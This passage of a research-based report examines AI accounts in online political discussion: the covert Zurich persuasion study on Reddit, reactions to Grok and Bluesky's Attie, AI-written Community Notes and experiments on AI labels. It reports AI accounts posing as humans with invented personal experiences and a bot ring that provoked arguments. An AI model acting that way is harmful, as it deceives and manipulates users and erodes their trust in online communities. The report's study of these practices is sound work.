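Whether the findings justified deception depends partly on what was already known. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had also found AI to be more persuasive than most people. A field study could still have shown whether this holds when users believe they are talking to a person. But the Zurich design could not separate the models' skill from the effect of invented personal experiences, which weakens the case that it supplied that evidence. "Bad science is bad ethics," said Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission.

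The moderators said they would have refused permission, and that even a properly designed study would have been unethical if conducted this way. Their argument concerned the community as well as the people who received AI replies. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the subreddit could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

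Ordinary consent procedures do little to address this kind of harm. Researchers cannot ask all 3.8 million subscribers for consent, and even people who never encountered one of the accounts may trust the forum less. The moderators wanted the university to require researchers to get explicit permission from moderators before interacting with users. This would protect the community but give volunteers a veto over research, including research that might embarrass a forum. The moderators had not generally kept researchers out, and said they had helped more than a dozen academic teams.

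#### OpenAI's offline copy

The moderators cited OpenAI as their main example of a better method. The company had used a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions to test how persuasive its models were, so the models never posted on the subreddit or posed as people to its users. The moderators told 404 Media that they had no objection to this.

The original posters never saw the replies, so they could not award deltas to them. An offline test can compare the quality of arguments, but it can't measure how a poster reacts to someone they believe has lived through the events described. Munger considered the two studies otherwise the same, and attributed any difference in results to users in the Zurich study believing they were dealing with real people.

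In some designs that fall between the two, participants agree to join a study but learn its exact purpose only afterwards, as the misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene have described. The volunteers in the University of Notre Dame experiment, for example, knew that bots were present. Such studies may underestimate how well deception works, but everyone in them has agreed to take part.

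Covert accounts also make the forum's archive less useful for later research. *I understand your perspective* (2026), another study of persuasion on r/changemyview, used about 20,000 posts with 1.2 million comments from before 2016, which are old enough that no language model could have written them.

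## How users respond to accounts they know or suspect are AI

The r/changemyview users who awarded deltas to the Zurich team's accounts thought they were rewarding a person. People who know or suspect that an account is AI-driven may treat it differently, and their likes, replies, blocks and accusations give some idea of how.

No published study appears to have measured how people vote on a declared AI account that argues for a political position, like the housing bot in the earlier example. X users rate AI-written fact-checking notes for helpfulness, but those ratings don't measure whether they welcome an AI in an argument. The closest evidence concerns Grok, which answers political questions in public threads under its own name, but only when somebody tags it.

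### What people ask Grok to do

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from the first twelve weeks after X built Grok into its threads in March 2025. They used a language model to label the exchanges by topic and purpose. Politics was the most common topic, appearing in 38.0 percent of exchanges, though an exchange could have several topics. This share is approximate because two research assistants who labelled a sample by hand agreed only moderately on topics.

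About four in five requests were replies in existing threads. People most often wanted information (36.6 percent) or asked whether something was true (17.8 percent). Another 12.5 percent involved debate, such as asking Grok who was right, and only 0.4 percent were harassment.

Bobek and colleagues sampled Grok's replies and did not follow individual users. In their sample, 76.8 percent of users appeared only once. They interpret this as widespread but shallow use, although a regular user could easily appear only once in such a sample. Users who appeared more often were more likely to bring Grok into a debate.

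Tagging an assistant does not always show trust in it. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another assistant X users can tag, between February and September 2025. Most seemed to reflect genuine doubt, but spot checks suggested that some users tagged the bot to mock the person who posted. Users who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

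### Likes and replies to Grok

In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) compared how X users respond to Grok and to people in the same conversations. They searched for Grok's replies from March to early October 2025 and reconstructed the threads above them, which gave them 182,707 threads with about 1.1 million posts. They don't report how much of the discussion was political, but most of the largest topics were political or socially contentious, including Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety.

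The researchers left out the post that started each thread, because it usually gets far more attention than the replies. These are the averages for the remaining posts:

| Average per post | Humans | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 54.5 | 38.8 |
| Replies | 4.48 | 2.55 |
| Reposts | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Bookmarks | 2.54 | 2.19 |
| Quote posts | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Grok received 29 percent fewer likes and 43 percent fewer replies. The differences in the other three rows are small, and their margins of error overlap.

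A few viral posts strongly affect these averages. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median Grok reply had no likes, reposts or replies. To limit the effect of viral posts, Migliarini and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that uses the logarithm of each count and compares posts within the same thread. In this model, Grok posts received 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than human posts. When they compared all posts regardless of thread, they called the difference in likes practically negligible. If one human post and one Grok post were picked at random, the human post was barely more likely to be the one with more likes.

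The gap in likes is therefore much smaller than the averages suggest. The gap in replies looks more substantial, but part of it may come from how the researchers collected the data. They started with a Grok reply and fetched the post it answered, then the post that one answered, and so on. Every human post found this way has at least one reply, while the Grok reply at the bottom of the thread may have none. The statistical model adds one to every count before taking the logarithm, so a post with no replies scores 50 percent below a post with one. That difference alone could produce a gap as large as the one reported.

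People also have less reason to reply to Grok. If someone asks when a law passed and Grok gives the date, the exchange is finished. A person answering the same question may add an opinion that others argue with.

Visibility could affect both likes and replies. Bobek and colleagues found that X had displayed the median Grok reply only 44 times, and that people typically called on Grok about five hours after a thread began. Late replies under other replies reach few readers. Migliarini and colleagues found that human posts did better at every depth in a thread, so position alone does not explain the gap. However, their model does not adjust for how many people saw each post.

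The study's explanation is that Grok has a neutral tone and no social identity or reputation, so people use it without giving it the approval they would give a person. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The study also cannot separate a reaction to AI in general from a reaction to Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company and has its own reputation among X's users.

### Using Grok in an argument

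Some people may prefer to have Grok correct strangers, because doing it themselves often leads to insults. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies to false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Half the replies corrected the claim in the person's own words, and half asked Grok to assess the claim or cited its answer. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 direct corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 that used Grok.

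The difference is striking, but the two groups were not equivalent. Someone who asks Grok whether a claim is true has not called the poster wrong, so the poster has less reason to retaliate. Caramancion also included only corrections that had received a reply. When a user tagged Grok, Grok's own answer could count as that reply, while a direct correction would usually need one from another user. The sample may therefore overrepresent direct corrections that provoked someone.

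The study suggests that a declared AI account can draw some of the hostility away from the person who calls on it. It counted attacks on the person who made the correction, so it does not show whether people were polite to Grok.

#### Which side the assistant favours

An assistant that people ask to settle arguments may respond better to one side than the other. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The study measured the models' responses to people rather than users' reactions to AI, but those responses affect what users see when they call an assistant into a thread.

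One study used 5,376 debates from Debate.org, where two people argued opposite sides of a question and readers voted for a winner. The researchers presented the debaters' arguments to models over up to five turns and recorded whether the models accepted or challenged them. By the last turn, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing debaters in 39.0 percent of cases, those of right-wing debaters in 15.5 percent, and those of the radical right in 3.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as apparent expertise, the gap between left and right was 7.6 percentage points.

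When given both sides of a debate, a model chose the left-wing participant in 61 percent of the comparisons that included one, and the right-wing participant in 33 percent. The human readers' votes were spread much more evenly across the political groups.

To test whether the gap arose because left-wing debaters often defend positions that the models already tend to agree with, the researchers ran nearly 150,000 further conversations with simulated debaters, some of whom had to defend a position that did not match their politics. When the position was conservative, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing debaters 37.0 percent of the time and those of radical-right debaters 10.8 percent of the time, so agreement with the position could not account for this difference. But the arguments still differed. A left-wing debater might oppose a tax because workers would pay it, and a right-wing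 debater because it gave the state too much power. The models may have accepted some reasons more often than others, whoever gave them.

The bias also depended on training. The researchers further trained copies of two Qwen models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Grok's developer. In the larger model, the left's advantage was 8.6 percentage points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. In the smaller one, the left had a 13.1-point advantage after training on Wikipedia, while the right had a 1.2-point advantage after training on Grokipedia. Elbouanani and colleagues warn that these copies do not reproduce Grok. Their results show that a company's choice of training text can change which side a model treats more sympathetically. Users of a platform assistant would have difficulty noticing this from a single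 reply.

### Awards from humans and bots on Reddit

Grok and human users are hard to compare because they write different things. An experiment can avoid this problem by having apparent humans and apparent bots do the same thing. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, July 2026) reports such an experiment on Reddit.

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards to users of 12 general advice and information subreddits. They avoided politics, among other topics. Each award, a badge that appears under a post or comment, cost about a dollar. The researchers' accounts looked like either a typical user or an obvious bot, and the message with each award began "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop".

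The message then gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or a lottery that the post had won. Combining the two types of account with the four reasons made eight versions, and a ninth group received nothing. The 2,442 users were randomly assigned to the nine groups, with about 270 in each. Only the recipient could see who had given the award and why.

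Recipients were significantly more likely to reply privately, usually with a friendly thank-you, when the award seemed to come from a person. Among senders who seemed human, those who mentioned a lottery got fewer replies than those who praised the recipient's logic or morals.

The awards did not make people post more. In the 12 hours after a bot gave them a lottery award, users posted less, and less positively, than the group that received nothing. Posts by people who had received moral praise from an apparent human got slightly more votes.

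These last results are weak because the researchers made many comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. They had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected figures after getting unexpected results. The clearest sign that the bot lottery discouraged people was that they wrote less text. The p-value was 0.009, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 0.9 percent of the time if the lottery had no effect. Comparing eight groups with the control group would normally require a p-value below about 0.006, so even this result does not meet the threshold.

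The difference in private replies is more convincing, but it may not reflect hostility to bots, since many people would see no point in thanking a program. The messages also came from a template and contained no political argument, so the experiment cannot show how people would answer a bot that disagreed with them.

Like the Zurich team, Oda and colleagues did not ask users for consent, and their human-looking accounts were a mild form of deception. The London School of Economics had approved the design. About six months into the experiment, Reddit shadowbanned two of the human-looking accounts, while the others continued to operate.

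### AI help inside a discussion

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues studied how a conversation changes when people can use AI to help with their comments. They divided 680 US participants into groups of five on a discussion platform built for the experiment. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

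Some groups had no AI. Each of the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, feedback on drafts, conversation starters, or suggested replies. Participants wrote longer comments with every tool. In the chat groups, for example, the average comment grew from 19 words to 29.

Dislikes rose in every group that had an AI tool, although participants with suggested replies also gave more "love" reactions. Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups found the comments less informative and lower in quality than participants without AI did. Every AI group except the one with suggested replies also gave lower ratings to the replies they received.

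Suspicion was also higher in groups with AI tools, where participants thought that between 37.7 and 43.6 percent of the others were using AI, compared with 13.8 percent in groups without them. Participants often described AI-written text as robotic, generic or impersonal and said it was easy to spot. But everyone in the groups with AI tools had one and could guess that others did too, so the higher estimates do not show that participants could recognise individual AI-written comments.

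Nearly everyone in the chat groups used the assistant at least once, but only 13 to 16 percent of their comments overlapped directly with its text. Many used it to check facts or find ideas and then wrote their own comments. A reader could therefore correctly suspect that someone had used AI even when that person wrote every word.

Readers may have disliked the longer comments, the generic style or the idea that AI was involved, but the experiment did not test these separately. The conversations were also not typical of political argument on X, since participants knew they were in a study and only one of the three topics was political.

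### The blocking of Attie

In March 2026, Bluesky announced an AI assistant called Attie. Attie lets people build their own feeds by describing what they want to see, according to Mashable's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. Attie's account does not argue about politics.

Within days, about 125,000 users had blocked the account for Bluesky's new AI tool and only 1,500 had followed it, a ratio of 83 to one. It was by then the second most blocked account on the platform, behind Vice President JD Vance with 180,000 blocks and ahead of the White House with 122,000 (Silberling, 2026, *Bluesky's New AI Tool Is Already Its 2nd Most Blocked Account*).

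Very few of the people who blocked Attie can have been reacting to its behaviour, because only conference attendees had access and others had to join a waiting list. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) points out that most people who blocked the account had never seen a post from it. It argues that the comparison with Vance is misleading, because people blocked him after seeing something he had said or done. The total may also include subscribers to shared block lists who never chose to block Attie in particular.

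Attie took no side, so political disagreement cannot explain the blocks. They show that many Bluesky users were hostile to the account because it was an AI, though some were probably also protesting against the company's decision to build it. Bluesky's rules would allow the housing bot, but some of its audience might likewise block it before it posts its first argument. The blocks on Attie don't indicate how large that share would be, because people who don't mind an AI account usually do nothing.

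### The "respectfully disagree" bots

Bluesky users encountered another kind of AI account in December 2024. Willison's *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* described bots that automatically replied to people's posts to say they respectfully disagreed, apparently to provoke the posters into continuing the argument.

One bot revealed part of its instructions, which were to disagree clearly and respectfully in under 300 characters. The example reply said that someone's wish for time to think about a pardon suggested a lack of preparedness and critical thinking. On its own, such a reply could pass for an ordinary, slightly irritating comment. People came to recognise the bots by seeing the same polite formula in many threads.

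The bots' purpose was unclear. Bluesky offered no way to earn money from a following, and Willison doubted that replies like these would attract followers. He quoted a user called rahaeli, who theorized that someone was developing the software on Bluesky to rent it out later. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people answered, blocked or reported the bots.

A high number of replies to an AI account may show that people believed it, enjoyed arguing with it or wanted to tell it to go away. If the account was built to provoke replies, even an angry one is a success. On X, denouncing a suspected bot in a reply may also help it reach a larger audience.

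### Calling opponents bots

People often accuse others of being bots on much weaker evidence than a repeated formula. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) reports more than 9 million bot accusations made in English on Twitter between 2007 and 2022.

The meaning of "bot" changed over that period. Until 2016, accusers tended to use it alongside words such as "software" and "script", often against accounts that posted repetitive messages. From 2017 they more often used it alongside "troll", "idiot" and "moron". In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about political subjects, including elections and the pandemic. Some exchanges consisted of two users calling each other bots.

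Assenmacher and colleagues also estimated the political leanings of 2,670 pairs of US users from the accounts they followed. The most common pattern was a left-leaning user accusing a right-leaning one. Users on the left also accused each other fairly often, while users on the right rarely did.

These figures alone do not show that people call opponents bots more readily than allies. People who argue on X often argue with opponents, so most accusations would target the other party even if everyone judged both sides equally. The accounts on one side might also behave more like bots. To test for bias, researchers need to show people from both parties the same accounts.

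In 2020, Yan, Yang and colleagues asked 656 participants to judge whether Twitter profiles belonged to humans or bots (*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*). Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. Both mistakes fit a tendency to see political allies as human and opponents as bots.

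Research led by Adam Waytz of the Kellogg School of Management also found that people more readily attributed posts they disagreed with to bots, according to *Is There a Bot Behind That Tweet?*, a summary by BlueSky Thinking, a publication unconnected with the Bluesky platform. The researchers called this "political bot bias", and it persisted when people had to distinguish real bot posts from human ones. People also trusted a post much less when they thought a bot had written it.

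*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) reports two studies of US users. In a survey of 452, people tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents instead of seeing bots as a threat to everyone. In an experiment with 619 others, partisanship explained systematic errors in telling human profiles from bots. Participants generally wanted to avoid interacting with bots, so someone with this bias could avoid real opponents while continuing to talk to bots that agree with them.

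These experiments are good evidence of partisan bias, but they concern Twitter bots in general and do not measure how often people now accuse political opponents of using a language model. That accusation can be harder to disprove than being called a bot, because passing a human check does not show who wrote a comment.

People also disagree about what AI writing looks like. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) compared students' descriptions of AI writing with the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for flagging text as AI. Students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Readers of a political thread could therefore accuse a commenter of being AI for sounding either calm or passionate.

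### How often suspicion is right

Public accusations that an account was a bot were a poor guide to whether it was automated. Assenmacher and colleagues compared these accusations with scores from Botometer, an Indiana University tool that rated how bot-like a Twitter account was. From 2017 on, the number of people who had accused an account was almost unrelated to its score. Botometer also makes mistakes, which may explain some of the mismatch.

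In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed over a million checks that people made with Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023, after filtering out bulk use by researchers and programs. The checks were private, and account holders could not see that someone had checked them, so the people checking had less reason to perform for an audience.

The typical account people checked with Botometer was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical active account, and had more followers. It did not fit the stereotype of a new account with a string of digits in its name. Political words and hashtags were more common among checked accounts than among accounts in general, while K-pop fans, who also post a great deal, attracted few checks. It is unclear from the logs whether politics made people suspicious or whether Botometer's users came across more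 political accounts.

Users' suspicions were more reliable when several people suspected the same account. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3 percent of them, compared with an estimated 12.9 percent of all checked accounts. The difference remained after he adjusted for bot score, followers and political content. X may have suspended many of these accounts for reasons other than automation, and most of the checks predate the spread of language models.

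Among accounts that crowds checked as possible bots, those that mainly reposted other people's material had fairly high bot scores. Those that mainly replied to others, often in long arguments, had the lowest scores of any group. Elmas suggests that the combative opponents crowds check are usually human.

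## AI-written Community Notes and the human ratings that decide them

X's fact-checking programme, Community Notes, formally allows AI to write notes on political disputes, but people decide which notes are published. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, also write these short notes, which correct a post or add context, and rate how helpful other contributors' notes are. According to X, a note appears publicly under a post only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

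AI writers joined the programme in September 2025, but only people rate the notes. Li, De and colleagues, some of them members of X's Community Notes team, had proposed this arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), expecting AI to deliver notes faster while human raters preserved trust in the system. X's slogan for the launch was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025).

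X's general rules bar a bot from posting in a stranger's thread unless somebody mentions it. But an AI-written note can appear under a post even if the post's author doesn't want it there, because X relies on the raters' approval rather than the author's consent.

### How an AI writer gets in

Anyone with an X developer account and an approved app can apply to run an AI note writer. According to X's documentation, each note may have up to 280 characters and must link to a source, and a writer may submit only one note per post.

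Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the rest of the process from inside the company. The bot needs its own X account, with a verified email address and phone number. Before raters see any of its work, its latest 50 notes must pass three automatic checks, none of which establishes whether a note is true. At least 95 percent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. Enough must also score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

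Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 submitted notes to raters and 19 were still active. The group behind the housing bot could use an AI note writer to correct false rent figures, but notes that argued for new apartments would probably fail the opinion check.

Purple text marks a note as AI-generated on the rating form and on the note's own page. Raters therefore know that AI wrote the note, but someone who reads it under a post without opening it may not.

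X supplies the AI writers with feeds of posts on which users have requested a note. Questions such as "@grok is this true?" also count as a sign that a post may need one. The smallest feed carries about 430 posts a day, and half of them are more than ten hours old when they reach it. Writers with a good record get access to larger feeds. The largest carries about 24,400 posts a day, with a median age of three hours.

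The record also determines how many notes a writer may submit. X calculates a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) ÷ all notes

If raters approve 22 of an AI writer's 100 notes, reject 2 and leave the rest undecided, its hit rate is 20 percent (approvals minus rejections), and it may submit up to 500 notes a day. At a hit rate of 10 percent, it may submit up to 50. If raters keep rejecting a writer's notes, its limit can drop to two a day.

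### How the ratings become a decision

A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. X uses a statistical model that tries to separate a note's helpfulness from its appeal to one side. It records each rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and predicts it as the sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X* explains:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

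The general average is the same for every rating. Leniency is higher for raters who approve of most notes. X infers the viewpoint scores from who has agreed with whom in the past and does not ask raters about their politics. The scores turn out to correspond roughly to left (negative) and right (positive).

The software adjusts all these scores until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. When a left-wing rater likes a left-leaning note, their two negative viewpoint scores multiply to a positive number, which explains the high rating without raising the note's helpfulness score. X shows a note if its helpfulness score is high enough, and X's public documentation has long put the basic threshold at 0.40.

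Suppose 80 left-wing raters, each with a viewpoint score of −1, and 20 right-wing raters, each with a score of +1, rate two notes. The overall average is 0.3, and all the raters are equally lenient.

| | Partisan note | Cross-partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
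| Note's viewpoint score | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.40 | Hidden | Shown |

For the partisan note, the model predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5), or 1, from a left-wing rater and 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5), or 0, from a right-wing rater. Both predictions match the actual ratings. In this example, the helpfulness score is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the general average, so the left gains nothing from having four times as many raters. A note that everyone on the left likes would also need approval from 40 percent of the right.

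As a further safeguard, the real calculation pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, which matters most when a note has few ratings. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear. X also holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side.

The formula measures agreement between raters who usually disagree and has no term for accuracy. The theory is that these raters will mostly agree on notes that are fair and well supported. Some evidence supports this. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, although people, not AI, wrote those notes. Raters have also kept bad AI notes from appearing, including one found by Columbia Journalism Review that called Donald Trump a "private citizen".

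### How AI notes do against human ones

The two main outside comparisons seem to contradict each other:

| Share of notes | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, all notes (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Shown, political notes (R Street Institute) | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Shown, one AI writer and people on the same set of posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two rows come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street Institute of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI wrote 31,464 of them. The comparison favours AI partly because AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure posts that few raters will see. The political category is approximate because R Street sorted notes by keyword.

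Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, removed much of this difference by comparing notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes. X showed a smaller share of the AI notes, but on posts with both kinds, people had written 66 percent of their notes before the AI wrote its own. The median human note collected 51 ratings, against 22 for the median AI note, and the scoring model penalises notes with few ratings.

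To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This difference was statistically significant but modest, and the shares of AI and human notes that would have appeared did not differ significantly. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71 percent of the time.

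Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better with raters across the political spectrum. The raw averages support this, but in a model that adjusted for differences between notes and between raters, AI authorship raised ratings by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, and by only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Because a note needs support from both camps, higher ratings from just one help it little.

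Raters gave fairly consistent reasons for their ratings. Compared with human notes, they more often credited AI notes with good sources and less often called them argumentative or biased, but more often complained that they weren't needed. Li and Bakker's AI note writer sometimes treated jokes and opinions as false claims, and R Street found notes that corrected memes as if they were serious.

Because every AI note carried a label, these studies show that people will approve text they know a machine wrote. Nobody rated the same notes without the label, so the studies can't show whether it raised or lowered the notes' ratings.

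### A bot for the midterms

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes trying to use the system on election rumours, which she has studied over several election cycles. Her bot watches for note requests about US elections and looks for evidence. Several models then sort the claims, draft corrections and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to the raters, because the bot is still "sometimes a bit janky".

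DiResta found that evidence was harder to obtain than she had expected. Polling hours and identification rules are easy to check if the bot can open the official page, but state and local government sites often block automated visitors. An election official may use Facebook to explain a suspicious-looking video, and people can read the explanation there but the bot can't. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. It could search posts on X, but DiResta would have to pay for access.

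New rumours are even harder, because someone with local knowledge has to find out what happened, and on election day the people who could do that are busy running the election.

*Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes another independent bot that writes notes on US political claims. The bot submits nothing if the fact-check it finds doesn't address the exact claim. It also discards any note in which the model wrote a web address itself, because an earlier version invented some addresses.

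Good evidence does not guarantee that a note will appear. During the vote count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press results page as it updated, and presented the changing numbers as evidence that the count was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk helped spread the claim. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published corrections. People and AI writers submitted about fifty notes against the claim, by DiResta's count, and X showed none of them.

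The scoring model works as designed in such a case. If one camp believes that officials, journalists and fact-checkers are all lying, it will reject a note that cites them, however neutral the wording. Better writing may win over raters who dislike a note's tone, which could help explain why AI does relatively well on political posts, but it does little for raters who reject the source. Even in R Street's favourable figures, about five out of six AI-written political notes did not appear.

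R Street also calculated that, among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8 percent of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5 percent of human notes. These rates are a poor guide to the most partisan claims because they exclude notes that X held back for one-sided support, as well as notes with too few ratings.

X's quotas could leave even more divisive claims without notes. A note that divides raters along party lines generally lowers its writer's hit rate, so a bot that specialises in election rumours may end up with a smaller quota than one that identifies old videos. X's own AI writer also discards drafts that a second model predicts raters will not approve. Some accurate notes on divisive claims may therefore never reach human raters.

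Readers who see no note under a false post cannot tell whether anyone has challenged it. Lowering the threshold for showing notes would make more corrections visible, but it would also show notes that only one side considers fair. Community Notes would then lose the requirement for agreement between opposing sides that distinguishes it from an ordinary vote. The design is well suited to claims on which opponents accept the same kinds of evidence, but election officials still need other ways to respond to claims on which they don't.

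### X as the largest AI writer

X opened its note-writing system to outside developers, whose bots were for a while its leading contributors. In November 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that an AI writer assigned the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since September 1, more than any other contributor. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator warned that power over the programme was passing to a few hobbyists and researchers.

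DiResta reported in October that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Miller and colleagues had described X's system, the Community Writer, the month before. It uses several accounts and two versions of Grok, one of which X has trained further on Community Notes data. Between June 2 and 29, 2026, the system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X showed.

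The Community Writer must use the same public interface and obey the same quotas as outside writers, and X has published the writer's code. X cannot make the Community Writer's notes appear without the raters' approval. X tells users that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. The promise not to edit is less reassuring when X's own software drafts most of the notes people see.

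Raters judge one note at a time, which protects against biased notes but not against a biased choice of posts. If an AI writer corrected one party's false claims twice as often as the other's, every note could still be accurate and acceptable to both sides. R Street raises a similar concern that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant. None of these studies shows that X's writer is slanted. Outsiders can investigate this because X publishes the notes and ratings, unlike the records of most of its other moderation.

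### What is left for people to do

AI writers have increased the number of corrections. Miller and colleagues report that helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. They describe AI notes as adding to human work, and point out that 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note in June had no AI-proposed note.

Their figures also suggest that somewhat fewer human-written notes now appear. For every 100 helpful notes before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If X's AI writer still had its June share of 52 percent, all other writers together produced about 89. Some of those came from other AI writers, so the human total would be lower. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months. Some people may have stopped writing, or found that an AI had already made their point. X's AI writer submitted the earliest surviving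 note on 60 percent of the posts where both it and another writer proposed one.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note when someone requests one and contributors improve it through suggestions and ratings, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

Raters' time is now the main constraint. More than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings. AI writers use this time more efficiently than human writers, as R Street calculated that X collected 304 ratings for each AI note it showed and 908 for each human one. But raters also marked AI notes as not needed 277,282 times, which amounts to about 6,900 hours of volunteer work at R Street's assumed 90 seconds per rating.

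To save raters' time, X's AI note writer checks a note's ratings every minute and may delete the note after only three ratings if its model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This means a note can be deleted before a wider range of raters has seen it.

Human ratings can also be manipulated. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The note, which had been visible, lost its helpful status about a day later. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

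Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace part of this weakness to the scoring model. After accounting for viewpoint, the model gives careless and strategic raters as much influence over a note's helpfulness score as any other rater. They propose a model designed to resist manipulation and reach decisions with fewer ratings. Covert AI accounts could exploit the same weakness if their operators got them accepted as contributors. X requires contributors to have a verified phone number and an account more than six months old. These requirements make such an attack harder but don't establish that a person chose each rating.

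## What disclosure does to persuasion

Experiments on persuasion can separate the effect of an AI label from the effect of the text, which the Community Notes studies could not do. Participants read the same text or talk to the same chatbot, and researchers vary the information they give about it.

Identity disclosure means telling people they are dealing with an AI, and intent disclosure means telling them what the AI has been instructed to persuade them of, and how. In most of these experiments, identity disclosure made little difference to persuasion, while intent disclosure could cut it by about half. The experiments took place in surveys and research chatrooms, not on social platforms, where people can scroll past an account or block it.

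### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, on geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes, or the legal liability of social media platforms. They had GPT-4o write one message per policy in mid-2024 and corrected its factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had written it, and told a third group nothing about the author.

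Most participants believed the labels. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent thought an AI had written the message, and of those who saw the human label, 89.3 percent thought a person had. Without a label, 39 percent thought a person had written it, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no measurable difference. The AI label changed this shift by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and reduced it by 1.04 points compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants judged the message about equally accurate under every label and were about equally willing to share it.

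Comparing the AI label with no label is more relevant to social platforms, because posts by people would normally carry no label. It is also a fair test, because most readers learned something from the AI label that they had not known or been sure of.

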